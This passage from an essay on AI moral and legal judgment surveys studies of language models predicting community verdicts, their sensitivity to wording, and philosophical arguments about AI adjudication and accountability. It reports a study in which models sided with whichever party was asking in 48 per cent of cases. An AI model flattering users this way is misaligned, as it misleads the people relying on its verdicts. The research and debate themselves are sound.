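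The result is compatible with the descriptive view, because "descriptive" has a different meaning in the experiment. The workers described dogs and meals, whereas a norm report describes people, as in "Most workers say that this dog breaks the rule." A program can learn from that kind of description too. The experiment shows that an investigator who wants people's verdicts should ask for them directly rather than derive them from descriptions of the dogs and meals.

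It also does not show how lenient a court should be. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether the correct method is to settle the facts first or to reach a verdict and then give reasons for it. The workers were also judging invented rules, and nobody's home was at stake, so a real tenant's neighbours might be more lenient or less. A building's managers would still be choosing the stricter policy if they installed a descriptively trained system, perhaps without realising they had made a choice.

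### How models judge particular cases

A language model can read about the nurse and give a verdict without a list of factual conditions, and recent models can predict ordinary people's verdicts well. In a 2025 study, Pontus Strimling and colleagues measured how close models and people came to the average judgment of what was socially appropriate in 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5 came closer than every human participant, and GPT-5 came closer than 97.8 per cent of them. This doesn't mean that the models understand norms better than people do, because individuals' unusual opinions count against them in such a comparison. But it is strong evidence that a model can apply familiar norms to short descriptions.

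Real disputes are harder because people often disagree about them. Chen and colleagues extracted more than 7 million verdicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They cite an earlier collection of 32,000 dilemmas from the forum, many of which divided readers.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compared ten models with 51,776 readers' judgments of 1,618 such dilemmas. To discourage models from relying on remembered posts, the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and kept only those that a model never recognised as coming from the forum. The models came close to the readers' verdicts when nearly all readers agreed. Across all dilemmas, the proportion of "acceptable" verdicts from the best single models differed from the readers' by an average of 25 percentage points. The gap rose to about 34 points on the dilemmas that divided readers most, because the models usually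 settled on one answer, most often "acceptable".

The models' reasons were also less varied than the readers'. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for the readers' ten most common. Autonomy alone made up 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of the readers'. When the researchers prompted models with values that readers tended to raise on the same topic, the match with readers' judgments improved by 64.3 per cent, so part of the gap came from how they had asked the question. The models included GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, which newer ones have replaced, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for today's systems.

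#### Wording and flattery

A useful verdict should depend on what happened, not on how someone tells it. To test whether models' verdicts do, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 dilemmas from the same forum and had a model rewrite them in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and found that all preserved the central conflict.

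Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts. This is little more than noise, because the models changed their verdicts on 4 to 13 per cent of dilemmas when asked the same question again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts. One of these rewrites put the story in the third person, and the other kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?"

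Changing the instructions mattered even more. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, or moving the instructions within the prompt, changed many verdicts. Two such structured formats gave the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers added a format with no instructions, all three gave the same verdict only 35.7 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from sorting free-form advice into categories, since two people who did this by hand agreed on only 66.1 per cent of answers.

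These results are troubling for a court, where each side tells the story in its own way. But some of the changes may be more reasonable than they look. The forum's jargon indicates whose verdict to predict, and without it the model may give general advice instead. A fair test would name the community in every version and give the same rewrites to people, whose verdicts may also depend on who tells the story.

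A model's verdict can also shift in favour of the person asking. In a 2025 study of 11 models, Myra Cheng and colleagues presented moral conflicts from each party's side in turn. In 48 per cent of cases, the models cleared whichever party was asking. The two verdicts can't both be good predictions of what a community would say. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva held the narrator's side fixed and found that adding a line in which the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong often increased the blame the models assigned to the narrator. Adding that most people the narrator had talked to disapproved also increased the blame. A judge could guard against both problems by submitting neutral accounts from each side and treating any change in the verdict as a warning.

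#### Other cultures, experts and judges

A model may know a community's norm and still apply it badly. NormAd, a test that Abhinav Rao and colleagues published in 2025, tests these abilities separately, using short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Some prompts name only the country, and others state the relevant norm. Even when the prompt stated the norm, the best model was right 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95.6 per cent for people. The models did better on English-speaking cultures than on those of the global South. The best model was a small one from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current systems, but the same method would show whether their remaining mistakes come from not knowing a norm or from misapplying it.

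How well a model compares with experts depends heavily on the measure. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas against answers by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The New York Times*'s ethics column. They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. This shows that they found the advice persuasive, but it would show that the advice was right only if they were good judges of moral advice.

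Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran then tested GPT-5 on a dispute about which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges had done so in about half of their decisions.

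Those judges may have made mistakes, or they may have departed from the rule because they thought it unjust. A score for following the law counts both as errors. It would also count a judge's decision to acquit the nurse as an error if the decision went against the wording of a statute.

### Three meanings of a good verdict

The tests above use different standards for a verdict. A verdict that clears the nurse is a good *prediction* if most residents would say the same on hearing the facts. It is *right* if she really did nothing wrong or the law permits what she did. It is *authoritative* if the person who gives it is entitled to decide her case. A local reporter might predict the residents' reaction perfectly, and a law professor might reach the right answer in a seminar, but neither has the authority to acquit her.

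An accurate prediction of a community's verdict can still be a bad verdict. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that men and older people were more likely to receive negative verdicts on the Reddit forum. These users may have described worse behaviour, but if readers blamed them more for the same behaviour, an accurate model of the forum would reproduce this bias, and correcting it would make the predictions less accurate.

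Prediction is the easiest standard to meet for the second half of claim (5). "Residents would excuse the nurse" extends the norm report to a new case, and neither making this prediction nor checking it against a survey requires moral judgment. The arguments that computers face a limit in principle mostly concern the other two standards.

### Whether judging requires a point of view

Davis offers what he describes as the beginnings of an argument that there may be some legal work AI can never do, however intelligent it becomes. He argues that legal practice requires moral judgment, that moral judgment requires a first-person perspective (the subjective point of view of a conscious being), and that AI may be unable to have one. He compares making AI more intelligent to multiplying zero by a larger number, which still gives zero.

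Few legal philosophers would reject the first claim entirely. Raz agrees with Shapiro that judges may have to apply morality, and compares this with a British court that applies Polish law to a case without making that law part of British law.

To support the second claim, Davis considers how people could supply AI's ultimate goals. They can give it moral principles or examples of right and wrong actions. They can also have it adjust principles and examples until the two fit together, a method the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. But then people must supply initial principles, intuitions about cases and a way to resolve conflicts between them. They also have to step in when circumstances or moral values change, or when the original judgments turn out to be mistaken.

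The natural objection is that an answer can be right no matter who or what produced it. A calculator adds correctly without any experience of numbers. Davis strengthens this objection by allowing that moral questions may have objectively correct answers, even if finding them takes a subjective point of view. If the nurse did nothing wrong, a program that gives that answer is right.

He could reply that somebody must still be able to tell when the program is right. People can check a calculator by counting, but they can check a moral verdict only by making a moral judgment. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that the program's verdicts would be worse than theirs. The program's dependence on people for a starting point doesn't show this either, since children also get their first moral principles and examples from other people. The important question is whether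 a learner can later criticise what it was taught. Researchers could test this in a model by training it only on text from before some moral reform and seeing whether it produced the reformers' arguments.

The third claim is the least certain. Davis argues that science hasn't explained consciousness, free will or the unity of the self in a way that captures what it is like to make a decision. Computers seem fully explainable in physical terms, so he doubts they have such experience. He draws on John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and answers Chinese questions by following instructions for matching symbols. The answers could fool a native speaker, but the person understands no Chinese.

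Searle's example shows that convincing answers don't prove understanding, but it doesn't show that a computer could never understand, and Searle himself did not claim that machines can't be conscious. A physical explanation of a computer also doesn't prove that it has no experience. Brains are physical too, and if a scientific description of a brain leaves out an experience that is really there, a description of a computer might do the same. Davis acknowledges that many thinkers see nothing in biology that a computer would necessarily lack, and he leaves the question open. In any case, his argument doesn't rule out a program that predicts how residents would see the nurse.

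### Seeing the person in the case

In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, the philosopher van Grunsven (2026) makes a more recent argument about what a judge notices before she reasons about it. She starts from everyday encounters, such as a parent who feels a child shiver and wraps her up without first inferring that she is cold and then that cold children need blankets. Van Grunsven calls this moral perception, which means perceiving other people as having minds and lives that matter.

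People often fail at it. For example, she describes a long history of others treating autistic people's gestures as meaningless. But people can improve, as when a non-autistic parent gradually learns to understand an autistic child's expressions. On her account, which builds on the work of the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, nobody ever finishes this task, because people keep changing and any fixed picture of them becomes wrong.

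Van Grunsven argues that modern law, at its best, helps people to see one another better. It does this partly by bringing a judge face to face with a defendant, whose circumstances can call a general rule into question. AI systems work with data that somebody has already put into a usable form, so they may miss whatever doesn't fit that form. She also thinks perception depends on being a living creature with needs, since nothing would stand out to a being with no concerns.

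This argument gets some support from the finding that models change their verdicts when the narrator's point of view changes. A program that receives a written account depends on what the writer noticed. If the police report on the nurse says only that she "filmed a grieving family", the program won't know about the seizure, however well it applies norms. But the same limit applies to any judge who works from documents, as appeal judges mostly do. A program could also ask questions or watch a recording of the hearing.

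Human perception is largely a trained habit. Van Grunsven says communities teach their members what to notice and how to respond, and she accepts that this teaching can pass on prejudice. She reports that employers won 92 per cent of court cases under the Americans with Disabilities Act in the decade after it took effect. The Act required judges to recognise disabled people's claims to work, but she thinks judges' habits of perception can undermine such progress. If a judge's habits come from thousands of encounters, it is not obvious why a model's habits, formed from an enormous number of written encounters, should always be worse.

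She could answer that a judge can be surprised by the person in front of her and learn from it, while a system that extrapolates from past rulings would repeat them. This is a real risk for a system that nobody updates. Researchers can test whether a model notices an unexpected but important detail by hiding the nurse's reason for filming among many irrelevant facts in a long case file and comparing how often models and judges find it.

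Van Grunsven is also concerned that if courts let programs handle the particulars, law schools may stop teaching future judges to attend to them. Society may then become worse at seeing people even if its verdicts are accurate, and testing the programs' answers would not reveal that loss.

### Making law and answering for it

When a case is new enough, the judge does more than apply a norm. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues point out in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that judges in common-law countries such as England and the United States also make law, because later courts have to follow their decisions in similar cases. If the judge acquits the nurse because she filmed in order to help, the decision creates an exception for everyone who does the same. The judge therefore has to ask what rule would be good for people beyond this case.

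Valvoda and colleagues divide the obstacles to automating this work into technical ones, which better models might remove, and inherent ones, which would remain even if a program performed as well as a person. They count moral judgment among the technical obstacles. Models trained on old rulings tend to repeat past interpretations, while judges sometimes reinterpret precedent to meet new needs. Such a model's success is also hard to assess because litigants, politicians and the public disagree about what makes a ruling morally good. A lawyer's work is easier to assess because it succeeds if it persuades the judge, so Valvoda and colleagues think researchers should concentrate on automating parts of the lawyer's job instead.

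They also wrote that legal models couldn't give reasons for their decisions, but current models readily do. It is still unclear whether those reasons are what led to the verdict. A similar doubt applies to human courts. Balagopalan and colleagues note that US Supreme Court justices vote on the outcome before one of them writes the opinion justifying it. But a judge who signs an opinion commits herself to its reasons, and lawyers can hold her to them in later cases. Programmers could also require a system to follow its own earlier reasons, and test whether it does.

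The inherent obstacles concern power and responsibility. Thousands of judges work separately and can correct one another's mistakes, whereas a single system could repeat the same mistake in every courtroom before anyone could challenge it. It may also be unclear whether to blame the researchers, the company that sells the system or the court that uses it for a mistake. In *State v. Loomis*, a defendant challenged his sentence because it had been influenced by a secret program that estimated his risk of reoffending. The court rejected the challenge, partly because the program used public data. Valvoda and colleagues add that courts in such cases have relied on a human judge remaining responsible for the decision.

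Others think that only someone who is subject to the law may judge under it. Davis describes two versions of this idea. Bradley Wendel holds that law consists of reasons people owe one another, so whoever gives a legal judgment must be a moral agent who can also be asked for reasons. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the judge and the defendant must in principle be able to change places. The judge could one day be tried for filming a stranger's seizure, but a program could not.

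This requirement is about entitlement, so a program couldn't meet it by being more accurate. It must be idealised somewhat to fit human courts, since a judge may sentence people for crimes that someone in her position would never be tempted to commit. It also assumes that AI systems aren't moral agents, which Davis considers reasonable for now but not certain for the future.

Valvoda and colleagues discuss a proposal to let software decide cases in the lower courts and have human judges review its decisions on appeal. The nurse could then appeal to a person who could answer for the result. But this would help her only if the judge reconsidered the case, and Van Grunsven cites the legal scholar Andrea Roth's warning that people who work with machines tend to defer to them. A judge who approves a program's verdict in thirty seconds has the authority to decide the case but has not exercised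 the judgment which that authority is supposed to guarantee.
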